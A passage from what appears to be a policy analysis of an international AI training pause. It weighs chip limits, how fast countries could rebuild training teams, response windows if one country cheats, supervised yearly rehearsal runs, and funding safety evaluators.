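| Limit on chip stocks | Mostly prevented | Stays |
| Limit based on breakout time | Stays unless the authority also limits chips | Stays, but can trigger a lower limit |
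| Plan A | Grows very large; governments destroy most of it if a country cheats | Stays, though companies must publish their research |

### Ready to restart or slow to cheat?

A country that kept its training teams in practice could restart more competently and respond faster if a rival cheated, but it could also cheat faster itself. If every country's capacity faded, both cheating and responding to it would be slower.

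Gan's numbers allow a rough estimate of how these effects combine. Suppose cheating begins a year into the pause, and a country whose teams have broken up needs six months to rebuild. Six months is the slowest estimate for a one-year pause. If the cheater had to rebuild first, it would start advancing at month 18, when the catch-up time is 7.1 months. A responding country that had to rebuild would lose six months of its window.

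| Who needs six months to rebuild | Response window |
|---|---|
| Neither country | 8.6 months |
| Only the cheater | 13.1 months |
| Only the country that responds | 2.6 months |
| Both countries | 7.1 months |

The agreement needs a window of at least 6.9 months at the original monitoring cost, so it would fail only if the responding country alone had lost its capacity. Similar losses on both sides would nearly cancel out. This assumes that inspectors are as likely to notice a secret rebuild as secret research. They might be more likely to notice a rebuild, because it could involve hiring people who had left and carrying out rehearsal runs.

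Governments could not easily ensure that both sides lost expertise at the same rate. Inspectors can count chips but not measure how well a former engineer remembers a training run. A government could give its experts other jobs and let them practice in secret while a more honest rival let its own disperse. The honest country would then have only 2.6 months to discover the cheating and respond.

It would therefore be safer to keep teams in practice openly, as the United States did with its nuclear laboratories during the testing moratorium, and to limit chips so that cheating would be slower. Each country could repeat an old training run every year in an inspected data center, with the same number of chips, while the other country's experts were present. This would preserve skill without producing a stronger model, but it would also show each side how the other worked.

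A single international project would let the countries practice together. Finke considers such a project as a condition for relaxing an agreement, but rates it poorly on precedent and on how much independence it would leave each country. The project could also become very powerful compared with any one member.

Keeping safety evaluators in practice creates less of a conflict. They could look for hidden faults in existing models and practice deciding whether to release a new one, and this work would help a secret training program relatively little. An agreement could therefore fund a full staff of evaluators even if it allowed each country only enough training staff for the yearly rehearsal.
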